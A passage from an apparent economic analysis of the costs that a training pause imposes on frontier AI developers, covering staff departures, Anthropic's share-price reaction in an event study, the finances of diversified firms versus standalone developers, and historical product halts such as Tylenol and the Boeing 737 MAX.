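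OpenAI also dismissed three researchers at the start of October, as its second halt was ending. It accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers replied that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Dismissals shouldn't count as evidence that a pause drives people away, though the dispute may put off recruits who care about safety.

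It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's delay will lead staff to leave. The company announced the delay on November 30, and few people could find a new job and resign within a week.

### The knowledge that leaves with them

Researchers who leave take unwritten knowledge with them. Training runs cost so much that few people ever manage one, and those who do learn to tell harmless fluctuations from the first signs of failure. Trade secret law can stop them from taking documents, but they keep their experience, and employers in California generally cannot enforce noncompete agreements.

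When staff leave, the developer can lack their knowledge for longer than the pause lasts. To use invented figures, suppose a developer pauses for six weeks and its head of pretraining leaves. If hiring a successor takes four months and the successor needs another four to learn the company's systems, the gap lasts eight months, almost six times as long as the pause. Colleagues may follow, as two other AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper to Anthropic. A rival that hires them gains some of the knowledge the developer has lost.

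AI-automated research reduces this loss, but more for routine engineering than for research leadership. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August, and the code and test results that AI agents produce stay with the company when an employee leaves. Agents can take over much of a departing engineer's routine work. But people still supervise that work and decide which research to pursue, so losing a good research leader probably sets a company back almost as much as before. AI agents may also increase a rival's gain, because a new recruit can direct the rival's agents to rebuild a familiar method faster.

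### Six weeks compared with a year

The estimates below apply three departure rates to a company with 5,000 employees, about the size of Anthropic, and leave out any new hires.

| Departure rate | People lost in six weeks | People lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usual rate, from SignalFire | 64 | 530 |
| OpenAI's usual rate, from SignalFire | 114 | 910 |
| Three times Anthropic's usual rate | 189 | 1,420 |

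If a six-week pause raised Anthropic's departures to OpenAI's usual rate, Anthropic would lose about 50 more people than normal. That estimate seems to err on the high side for a pause with an announced end, since most other research would continue and changing jobs often takes longer than six weeks. A short pause would do serious damage mainly if several of the 50 came from the small group that runs pretraining.

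Hiring replacements would cost little compared with Anthropic's revenue. Fore reports base salaries of up to $405,000 for senior software engineers at the company. If each replacement cost a full year's pay at that salary, replacing 50 people would cost about $20 million. Replacing the 380 extra people lost over a year would cost about $154 million, which is less than Anthropic earned in an average day in the third quarter. Share grants could make the cost several times as large, and a single offer like those Altman described could cost as much as replacing almost 250 engineers.

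In a year-long pause, a developer would fall about 14 index points behind at the recent pace of progress, further than Meta was when it released Llama 4, and its pretraining researchers would miss a year of work on the largest runs. Departures at three times the usual rate seem plausible, though no frontier developer has tested this. The developer could hire enough people to replace those who left, but it would struggle to attract training specialists while it wasn't training. Safety researchers might be easier to recruit, so it could end up with plenty of staff but too few who could restart a frontier run.

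Anthropic could prevent some departures by offering key employees bonuses conditional on their staying until training resumed. Paying $5 million to each of 1,000 employees would cost $5 billion, or about 2% of its reserves. OpenAI, which is still losing money, would find this harder to afford. Bonuses would not keep researchers' skills up to date, however, so even those who stayed might need months to catch up with rivals' methods.

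## How stock markets price a lag in AI

The stock market can react to a pause on the day a developer announces it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer halts produced no such reaction because neither company was listed at the time. Anthropic's November delay was the first pause announced by a standalone developer whose shares investors could trade.

### How an event study works

Researchers measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the whole market, normally from several months of prices before the news. The abnormal return is the part of the day's change that this usual relation does not explain:

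**Abnormal return = share's return − (a + b × market's return)**

Here b is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and a is its average return on a day when the market is flat. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5. If the market rises by 2%, the share should rise by 3%. If the share rises by only 1%, the abnormal return is −2%, and the news probably hurt the company even though its share price rose.

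Researchers then compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily swings. A 3% move is large for a food company's share but normal for one that often moves by 10%.

Other news on the same day can distort the result, because one price change can't be divided reliably between two causes. If the news under study leaks early, part of the reaction comes before the day being measured. Measuring over several days captures leaks and slow reactions but also more unrelated news. A newly listed share has too little price history to estimate a and b well.

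### Anthropic's shares on November 30

On the day Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose 15.86% to $106.45, their highest close since the listing (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). Its market value rose by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion. *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the same percentage and reports much smaller gains for the market, with the S&P 500 up 0.65% and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite up 1.45%.

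| Date | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, second day of trading | about −11% | about −3% |
| November 27, last session before the announcement | +11.0% | +2.3% |
| November 30, delay announced | +15.9% | +1.5% |
| December 1 | about +4% | +1.3% |

Anthropic's stock moved roughly four to five times as far as the Nasdaq on November 20 and November 27, based on figures from Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) for the first day and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) for the second. If the stock usually moves that far relative to the Nasdaq, it should have gained 5% to 7% on November 30, which leaves an abnormal return of about 9% to 11%. Subtracting only the Nasdaq's gain from Anthropic's leaves 14.4%.

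Neither result is statistically significant. Only five daily returns came before the announcement. Even after subtracting the Nasdaq's moves, the two shown in the table imply a standard deviation, or typical daily swing, of at least 6%. With so few days of data, an abnormal return would have to be about 18% to pass the usual significance test.

The shares kept their gain over the following days. The prices in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) imply a close of about $121 on December 3. According to 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), the shares fell by more than 5% in the first minutes of trading on December 4, then recovered to close up 4.1% at another record while chip shares fell sharply. That article is AI-generated, so the 4.1% figure needs some caution. If it is right, the shares closed that week at about $126, 37% above their price before the announcement.

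### What else could have moved the price

Much of the rise on November 30 was probably a rebound. From October 6 to November 20, the Nasdaq fell 17.9% and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 47.5% (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 offer price, which may have attracted bargain hunters.

Other AI shares recovered at the same time. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026), written before the market closed, reported that Anthropic was up 11%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to AI developers, were up almost 9% and almost 8%. Anthropic's abnormal return at that point was only two to three percentage points when measured against these two companies instead of the whole market, though it rose further before the close. The comparison is imperfect because good news for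 Anthropic is also good news for companies that sell compute. The difference was larger over a full week. Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026) reports that CoreWeave gained 23% and Nebius 18% over the same period.

News about cryptography is the strongest rival explanation for the rest. Over the weekend, rumors spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). On Monday, Reuters reported that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Cybersecurity shares jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. Investors were therefore trading on the cryptography news that day, and they may have bought Anthropic because such a discovery suggested that its unreleased models were very strong.

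金融界's *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026) reported that the discovery had little immediate practical use because the attack seems to need a quantum computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares still reached a new intraday high on December 3, although American agencies had said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. If the cryptography news raised the price, investors probably cared more about what it implied for Anthropic's research than about any danger to existing encryption.

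Nolan reports that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, after Amodei had published his essay. The weekend's rumors were also known by then, so the timing doesn't show whether the essay or the rumors caused the rise.

OpenAI's call for shared limits the same day may have slightly reassured investors who feared that rivals would pull ahead during Anthropic's delay. But OpenAI didn't promise to delay any training, so its statement gave them little reason to expect Anthropic to fall less far behind.

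정 also mentions a view in the market that stricter safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic. There is no direct evidence that this moved the price, but a simple calculation shows that shareholders could reasonably welcome the delay. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late and investors discounted them at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less, or roughly $13 billion based on its value before the announcement. The delay would make up for that loss if it lowered the chance of a company-destroying accident by a little over one percentage point.

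The same calculation shows why a six-week delay is hard to detect in the share price. A loss of 1.1% is too small to distinguish among daily moves of 11%. Investors would mark the shares down much further only if they expected Anthropic to lose customers or rank for years because of the delay. The rise is fairly good evidence that few of them did, since other news would have had to offset a very large loss, but it is much weaker evidence that they liked the delay.

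The gains in December also had other causes. The investment bank Baird began covering the shares that week with a buy rating, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Anthropic is also due to join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, so funds that track the index will have to buy its shares. Sina Finance (新浪财经) reports that OpenAI's revenue had fallen short of an internal target, which investors could read as good news for Anthropic, its main rival.

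If Anthropic extends the delay in January, the announcement will provide a better test. By mid-January, the shares will have almost 40 days of trading history, although purchases by index funds and sales by employees will have disturbed the price on some of those days.

### Earlier reactions to a perceived lag

Investors have had several chances to react when a large listed company seemed to be falling behind or catching up in AI. The table uses closing prices and leaves out dividends. Later returns are measured from the close before the news.

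| Company and date | News | Share's move | S&P 500 | Later return: share / S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, February 8, 2023 | Error in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot | −7.7% | −1.1% | +36% / +20% after a year |
| Alphabet, February 26, 2024 | Criticism of Gemini's images of people, which Google had halted | −4.4% | −0.4% | +20% / +17% after a year |
| Nvidia, January 27, 2025 | Attention to DeepSeek's R1 | −17.0% | −1.5% | +32% / +14% after a year |
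| Apple, March 7, 2025 | Delay of an improved Siri | +1.6% | +0.6% | +16% / +19% by the end of 2025 |
| Meta, May 15, 2025 | Report that its largest Llama 4 model was late | −2.4% | +0.4% | 0% / +16% by the end of 2025 |
| Alphabet, November 18–24, 2025 | Release and reception of Gemini 3 | +12% | +0.5% | +10% / +3% by the end of 2025 |
| Alphabet, November 30, 2026 | An investment bank's praise for Gemini 4 Neon | +7.4% | +0.7% | – |

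Alphabet's fall in 2023 is the most useful case because Google had already gone more than two months without releasing a rival to ChatGPT. Alphabet's shares gained about 7% between ChatGPT's release and February 7, slightly more than the Nasdaq. On February 7, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. The next day, news spread that an advertisement showed Google's chatbot, Bard, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value. Investors had tolerated the lack of a product but reacted strongly to a sign that Google's technology might be worse.

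In the 2024 case, Google actually halted a feature. On February 22, it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users complained about historically inaccurate images. Alphabet's shares rose by about 1% that day, though the S&P 500 rose twice as much. The shares fell the following Monday, after several days of criticism. Investors seem to have worried more about Google's competence than about the missing feature.

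When Nvidia's shares fell, investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if DeepSeek could train a good model cheaply. The fall is often described as a reaction to America losing its lead in AI, but Nvidia sells chips and wasn't a lagging developer. Meta's shares rose by about 2% on the same day, even though DeepSeek had released a strong competitor to its models. It is also easy to pick the wrong date for an event study. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, and Nvidia's shares rose over the rest of that week, so a study of only the days around the release would have missed the largest one-day loss of market value on record up to that time.

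Investors were also slow to react to Apple's delay. The shares rose on the Friday when Apple said its more personal Siri would take longer than planned, but fell almost 11% over the next week, while the S&P 500 fell a little over 2%. Worries about tariffs and sales in China were also affecting the shares, but some of the fall probably reflected Siri, since Apple had advertised the features to sell new iPhones and then couldn't deliver them on time.

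Meta's shares fell modestly after the Wall Street Journal reported that its engineers were struggling to make the model, known as Behemoth, much better than its predecessors. The report combined news of a delay with evidence of a technical problem. The release of the smaller Llama 4 models in April can't serve as a test because it came during a market crash over tariffs.

Meta's shares fell more sharply in October 2025, dropping 11.3% the day after the company announced that its spending would grow faster in 2026, largely to build AI capacity. Alphabet also raised its spending plans that week, and its shares rose. A large tax charge in Meta's results may explain part of the fall, but many investors clearly doubted that its spending would pay off. A developer that falls behind may therefore lose value again when it pays to catch up.

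Alphabet's shares gained 65% in 2025 as Gemini improved, but Gemini explains only part of the gain. In September a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the shares rose 9% the next day. The most recent gain, on November 30, 2026, is easier to connect to Gemini. Alphabet's shares rose that day on news of a good model, and Anthropic's jumped the same day despite news of a late one.

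### Whether investors punish the delay itself

In most of these cases, investors reacted more to evidence about ability than to lateness. Alphabet's shares fell when Bard and Gemini made mistakes and rose when its later models impressed people. Apple is the clearest case of a large fall after a delay, but the delay was also a sign that the company couldn't finish what it had promised. The sample is small, though, and is biased toward well-known price moves, because a delay that left a share price unchanged would seldom have made the news.

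Research on ordinary products supports the same reading. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied delay announcements by 101 companies and found that their market value fell by an average of about 5.25% after adjusting for market movements. At a discount rate of 10%, a six-month delay to all of a company's profits would reduce its value by less than that, and most companies have other products to sell in the meantime. Investors therefore probably took the announcements as a sign of deeper trouble. The same percentage of Anthropic's value before its announcement would be about $65 billion.

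Few academic event studies of AI models measure how investors react when a developer falls behind. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, the stocks of the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than those of the least exposed. Investors can evidently revalue many companies quickly after a release, but the study covers companies that might use AI, not developers that fall behind. No published event study appears to cover a training pause.

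If investors mainly punish developers for being unable to deliver, a voluntary pause should cost a developer less than an unavoidable delay. But outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, because a developer whose training run failed has every reason to call the delay a safety measure. Anthropic was more believable because it had released a record-setting model three weeks earlier and reports suggested it had even better ones in reserve. A developer that announced the same delay after a disappointing model would probably see its shares fall.

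### When a lower share price costs the company money

A fall in the share price takes no cash from the company. Shareholders bear the loss, and if the price recovers before the company needs to sell or grant shares, the fall may cost the business nothing.

A lower share price becomes a real cost when the company raises money. At $106.45 a share, Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares. To raise $50 billion, it would have to issue about 470 million new shares, equal to 3.5% of the existing total. If the price were 20% lower, it would have to issue about 587 million, or 4.4%. The company would receive the same cash, but its existing owners would give up a larger share of future profits. Lenders may also charge more, since a lower market value leaves them with less protection if the business does badly.

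Anthropic had completed its share sales ten days before the announcement (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Its reserves would let it wait out a low share price for a year or more, as long as its revenue held up. OpenAI has no daily share price, but it still needs new investment, and investors can demand a lower valuation or refuse to invest when it next raises money.

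A lower share price also means the company has to grant employees more shares to offer the same pay, and issue more shares for any acquisition it pays for in stock. These costs build up over months, so a brief fall matters much less than one that lasts through a round of hiring.

A share price can fall after a pause for unrelated reasons. Moadel notes that some of Anthropic's shareholders can't sell for 180 days after the listing, or until about mid-May 2027. If many of them sell then, the price could drop whether or not the company has paused training. Anthropic's new shares would still be worth less, but because of those sales rather than the pause.

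## Why the cost differs between diversified companies and standalone developers

Losing customers or investors threatens a standalone developer more than a diversified company, because a standalone developer sells almost nothing but AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could pay for a long pause with revenue from advertising, shopping or office software. But they also have those businesses to protect, which may make them less willing to pause.

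### Where the money comes from

The table covers July to September 2026, except for Meta, whose figures are a year older. Alphabet's results come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Microsoft's from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and Amazon's from the company itself (Amazon, 2026). The figures for the stakes come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), Lee's *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (2026), and Directions on Microsoft (2025).

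| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Revenue that could depend on a leading model, at most | Chips and distribution | Stakes in other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion | 24% (all of Google Cloud) | Own chips; Search, Android, Chrome | 13.4% of Anthropic |
| Amazon | $201.9 billion | $28.1 billion | 23% (all of its cloud, AWS) | Own chips; AWS | 14.6% of Anthropic, about 5% of OpenAI |
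| Microsoft | $92.3 billion | $45.9 billion | 36% (all of its cloud, Azure) | Own data centers; Windows, Office | 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; a small stake in Anthropic |
| Meta (2025) | $51.2 billion | $20.5 billion | 2% (all but advertising) | Own data centers; Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | – |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | Nearly all | Mostly rented chips; 44% of sales through cloud companies | – |
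| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | Nearly all | Mostly rented chips; ChatGPT | – |

The percentages count only direct sales, so they leave out any harm a weak model might do to advertising or office software. They are also far too high for the cloud companies, because much of the cloud revenue comes from storage and ordinary computing. *Microsoft Backlog Hits $627B, Azure Growth Steady at 39%, AI Revenue Soars* puts Microsoft's AI revenue at $37 billion a year in early 2026, about a tenth of the company's total.

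Even the upper limits on lost revenue differ widely. If each company's AI and cloud revenue fell by 4% a month for a year, or 39% in total, Anthropic would lose 39% of its revenue, Microsoft 14%, and Alphabet and Amazon 9% each.

Amazon can profit from AI without owning the best model. Its best open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier in December, yet AWS grew by 39% in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years. AWS sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects there to be six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years and most companies to use several. If he is right, Amazon could stop training its own models without losing many cloud customers.

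### What a diversified company can fall back on

Alphabet made $29.5 billion of operating profit in the quarter excluding its cloud business, more than two and a half times OpenAI's adjusted loss. Amazon's shopping businesses made $10.3 billion, based on the breakdown in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Either company could keep its AI researchers employed for years without selling any AI subscriptions.

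But they have less spare cash than these profits suggest. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending this year, and that Alphabet is also spending more cash than it brings in. A company that has already ordered buildings and chips still has to pay for them during a pause.

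But a cloud company can rent the freed chips to someone else. Jassy told investors that customers take new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. If Google paused its own training, it could lease the machines to customers, perhaps including Anthropic, so the freed equipment might cost it almost nothing. Anthropic has no cloud business. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that the money is due only as the clouds deliver the capacity.

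A diversified company can also buy a rival's model to keep its products up to date. Apple agreed in January 2026 to build its new Siri on Google's Gemini, and Microsoft uses Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's in its office software. People open these products for their messages, documents and photos, so most would stay while the company's own model was delayed. A standalone developer could also resell a rival's model, but it would be paying a competitor for its main product.

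### Why it may still refuse to pause

Google's main worry is Search, which brings in half of Alphabet's revenue. Losing 5% of Search revenue to a better chatbot would cost Google about $3.2 billion a quarter, as much as losing a tenth of its cloud revenue.

The evidence that this is happening is mixed. Clicks on Google's ads grew by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). But Search revenue rose by 12%, and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. He credits Google's AI investments for that growth, which gives him a reason not to interrupt them.

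Shareholders may also object to a pause. People who buy Amazon or Microsoft shares are not investing in a company with a safety mission, and neither company is a public benefit corporation. Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and expects to spend significantly more in 2027, so he would find it awkward to tell the same investors that Amazon was pausing its most advanced training. Because AI is a smaller part of the business, shareholders may also think they would lose less from an accident, and so see less to gain from caution.

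Anthropic's managers have more freedom. Under the structure described in its October filing, an independent trust elects a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Amazon and Google own only non-voting shares, so they can't vote down a pause.

Investors still have influence through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A pause long enough to reduce revenue could cost Anthropic some of the money it would need to resume. OpenAI's managers are less free in practice than Anthropic's because they need new investors to cover OpenAI's losses.

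Control varies even among diversified companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's. A shareholder vote would be unlikely to stop these founders if they wanted a pause. Amazon and Microsoft have no comparable owner, so their managers would need broader support.

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI is now part of a diversified company, because SpaceX also earns money from rocket launches and its Starlink satellite internet service. SpaceX is a landlord to a rival as well. Its compute deals with Anthropic could bring in more than $30 billion a year if Anthropic uses all the capacity.

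SpaceX would probably lose less from pausing xAI than Anthropic or OpenAI would from a pause of the same length, because it could try to rent out the freed chips and xAI is not in first place. The pause could still end xAI's recent progress with business customers, and the rental income would depend on Anthropic and OpenAI continuing to need SpaceX's machines.

### Owning part of a rival

A cloud company can protect itself against one developer's decline by owning shares in several developers and renting chips to all of them. Amazon, for example, owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both rent its computers.

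Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its 14.6% stake. Amazon also holds loans to Anthropic that it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A cap on Amazon's stake prevents the exchange for now, but the loans' value still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. If Amazon exchanged all the loans, it would own 23.6% of the company.

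Suppose a long pause cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion (an invented figure), about 7% of its worth on November 30. Suppose also that half of that value went to OpenAI, which gained $10 billion a year in sales and rented extra computing from Amazon to serve the new customers. OpenAI would need about $1.5 billion of computing a year if its ratio of revenue to serving costs matched the one in Anthropic's accounts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps about 39% of its revenue as operating profit.

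| Effect on Amazon | Amount |
|---|---|
| 23.6% of Anthropic's $100 billion loss | −$23.6 billion |
| 5% of OpenAI's $50 billion gain | +$2.5 billion |
| Rent that Anthropic has committed to pay | No change |
| Profit on the extra computing for OpenAI | +$0.6 billion a year |

Amazon would lose about $21 billion on paper, which is roughly a fifth of Anthropic's loss and less than Amazon's operating profit for a single quarter. It would keep collecting rent from Anthropic, which has promised to pay it at least $110 billion over ten years. Amazon would lose its fees on some Claude sales, but it can earn money when a customer picks a different model on its cloud.

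Google could even gain overall from the pause. It would lose $13.4 billion as a shareholder in this example, but it sells Gemini to many of the companies that buy Claude, and the customers Gemini won from Anthropic could be worth more than that loss. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies can see its prices and terms on their platforms, which could help them compete for those customers.

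This protection works only while the developer can pay for its computing. If a pause ruined a developer, the cloud company that had invested in it would lose both the value of its shares and the developer's payments. Microsoft is more exposed than Amazon, because in early 2026 OpenAI accounted for about $282 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $627 billion in contracted future revenue. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter. That is as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for the period, so OpenAI is paying its other bills with investors' money. A pause that frightened those investors would soon hurt Microsoft too.

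### What falling behind cost Google and Meta

Neither Google nor Meta has paused alone for long, but both have spent months or years behind the leaders because their models were weak or late.

In 2023 Google was clearly behind OpenAI, and it did not release its most capable new model, Gemini Ultra, to the public until February 2024. Yet Google's search revenue rose by about 8% in 2023, to $175 billion, and Alphabet's operating profit rose by 13%. Most people kept searching as before, which gave Google time and money to catch up.

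Google's recovery took two years. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and had the combined group build Gemini. It trained the models on its own chips and added them to products that billions of people already used. In August 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal with Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher who had left in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the overall lead in March 2025, and Gemini 3 was a popular success that November.

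Google's capital spending rose from $32 billion in 2023 to $91 billion in 2025. It would have spent much of this anyway to expand its cloud, so only part of it counts as the cost of the recovery. But few standalone developers could have raised that much while their models were second-rate.

By August 2026, Google had fallen months behind again, and its best-scoring public model was from Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. It was also losing market share and senior researchers, including Shazeer. Yet Alphabet's revenue grew by 25% in the third quarter, and its cloud revenue doubled. Some of that cloud growth came from renting chips to developers with better models, such as Anthropic.

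Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but its revenue still rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. Revenue grew because advertisers were paying to reach people on Facebook and Instagram, regardless of Llama's quality.

In June 2025 Meta tried to catch up by paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI group. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed the group's first major model because it performed worse than rivals' models in internal tests, and that executives had discussed licensing Google's Gemini in the meantime. Meta released the model, Muse Spark, in April but was still months behind.

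These cases are good evidence that a diversified company can survive a long lag, but they don't show that the lag cost little. Google and Meta might have grown even faster with better models, and their total revenue is so large that a few billion dollars of lost AI sales wouldn't be noticeable in it. Both companies also kept training throughout, so a full pause of the same length would probably have cost them more.

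### Would a slowdown favor the largest developers?

Critics of the industry's calls for restraint suspect that the leaders would benefit, because a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also sees a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch.

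Whether the critics are right depends on who has to slow down. If a rule stopped everyone from training stronger models, the leaders would keep their customers and their rank, and smaller companies would lose their chance to overtake them. Expensive testing and security requirements would also be harder on companies with little revenue. Among the leaders, the diversified companies could afford to wait longest. But if only the largest developers slowed down, the others would begin to catch up.

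A company that pauses alone has no such protection. Every rival, large or small, can keep improving and compete for the paused company's customers. If Anthropic paused for a year, many of its customers would probably move to OpenAI or Google, so the market could still become more concentrated, but with a smaller share for Anthropic.

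## Firms in other industries that halted their own products

No frontier developer has paused for a year, but companies in other industries have withdrawn products or stopped testing them for that long. Some recovered most of what they lost, while others gave up the business. Most of them stopped selling a product, whereas a developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models.

| Case | Length of halt | How voluntary | Before | During | After |
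|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson, Tylenol capsules, 1982 | About ten weeks | Voluntary | 35% of US painkiller market | 7% | Nearly 29% after a year |
| CVS, tobacco, 2014 | Permanent | Voluntary | Revenue of $126.8 billion (2013) | $139.4 billion (2014) | $153.3 billion (2015) |
| Samsung, Galaxy Note 7, 2016 | Permanent; next flagship phone after six months | Samsung's decision, after phones caught fire | 20.7% of smartphone sales (late 2015) | 17.8% (late 2016) | 18.2% (late 2017) |
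| Uber, self-driving tests, 2018 | Nine months | Voluntary at first; Arizona then banned the tests | Revenue of $7.9 billion (2017) | $11.3 billion (2018) | $14.1 billion (2019) |
| Boeing, 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | 20 months | Forced by regulators | 50% of Boeing and Airbus deliveries (2018) | 31% (2019), 22% (2020) | 43% (2025) |
| IBM, general facial recognition, 2020 | Permanent | Voluntary | Revenue of $77.1 billion (2019) | $73.6 billion (2020) | Not comparable, because IBM split in 2021 |
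| Cruise, driverless cars, 2023 | Almost 14 months, then closure | Forced in California, voluntary elsewhere | Little revenue | Almost none | Closed |
| Waymo, freeway rides, 2026 | Still under way in mid-November | Forced in California, voluntary elsewhere | – | Over 500,000 city rides a week | – |

For the three companies with market shares, a simple ratio makes the recoveries comparable:

**Share of the loss recovered = (later share − lowest share) ÷ (share before − lowest share)**

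Tylenol recovered 79% of its loss in a year. Boeing recovered 75%, but needed five years, and Samsung recovered only 14% in a year.

### How Tylenol won back its customers

In the fall of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles. According to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), the FBI had advised against a recall because it might encourage the poisoner, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) feared it would spread panic. The FDA changed its mind after an apparent copycat poisoning in California.

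Later accounts often give slightly wrong figures for Tylenol's loss and recovery of market share. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), for example, has its share falling from 37% to 7% and returning to 30%. Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), published a year after the deaths, gives 35%, 7% and nearly 29%. Neither set of figures supports the popular belief that Tylenol recovered completely within a year.

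The recall was also limited to capsules, which made up 35% to 40% of the Tylenol line. Tablets stayed on sale, so loyal customers could keep buying the brand. In a company survey, 87% of Tylenol users said the maker was not responsible for the deaths, yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again. Many of them evidently bought the capsules anyway, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask customers how they would respond to a pause.

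Estimates of what the Tylenol recall cost Johnson & Johnson range from $50 million to $300 million, depending on what is included. The recall cost about $100 million before tax, or $50 million after tax. The $300 million estimate in Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* also includes promoting the new packages. Johnson & Johnson could afford this because Tylenol brought in only about 7% of its sales, though 15% to 20% of its profits. James Burke, the chairman, told Moore that the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company.

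Two later withdrawals went less well. After another poisoning in 1986, Johnson & Johnson stopped selling over-the-counter capsules altogether, which cost it $85 million after tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss*. Rivals caught off guard by the first crisis were better prepared to take its customers this time.

In 2010 Johnson & Johnson recalled Tylenol products because of faults in its own manufacturing. Sales and market share fell, and In Vivo reports that the brand regained first place among American nonprescription painkillers only in early 2019. Customers probably forgave the 1982 poisonings, a crime by an outsider, more readily than careless production. But the 2010 problems also kept some products off the shelves for much longer, so blame may explain only part of the slower recovery.

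### Boeing and the shortage of substitutes

Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and American regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing survived the grounding and kept most of its customers. A 20-month halt would leave a frontier developer about 23 index points behind at the recent pace of progress.

Boeing's revenue from commercial aircraft fell from $57.5 billion in 2018 to $32.3 billion in 2019 (Boeing, 2020). The company kept building planes it couldn't deliver, and had around 400 in storage when it announced a production halt in December 2019 (Fortune, 2019). Most of its costs continued after it stopped sales, as they would for an AI developer that still had to pay rent on idle chips.

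Boeing's 2019 results show the cost of the grounding much better than its 2020 results. In 2020, Boeing delivered only 157 planes and its debt rose from $27.3 billion to $63.6 billion, but Boeing (2021) attributes this partly to the pandemic and problems with other aircraft.

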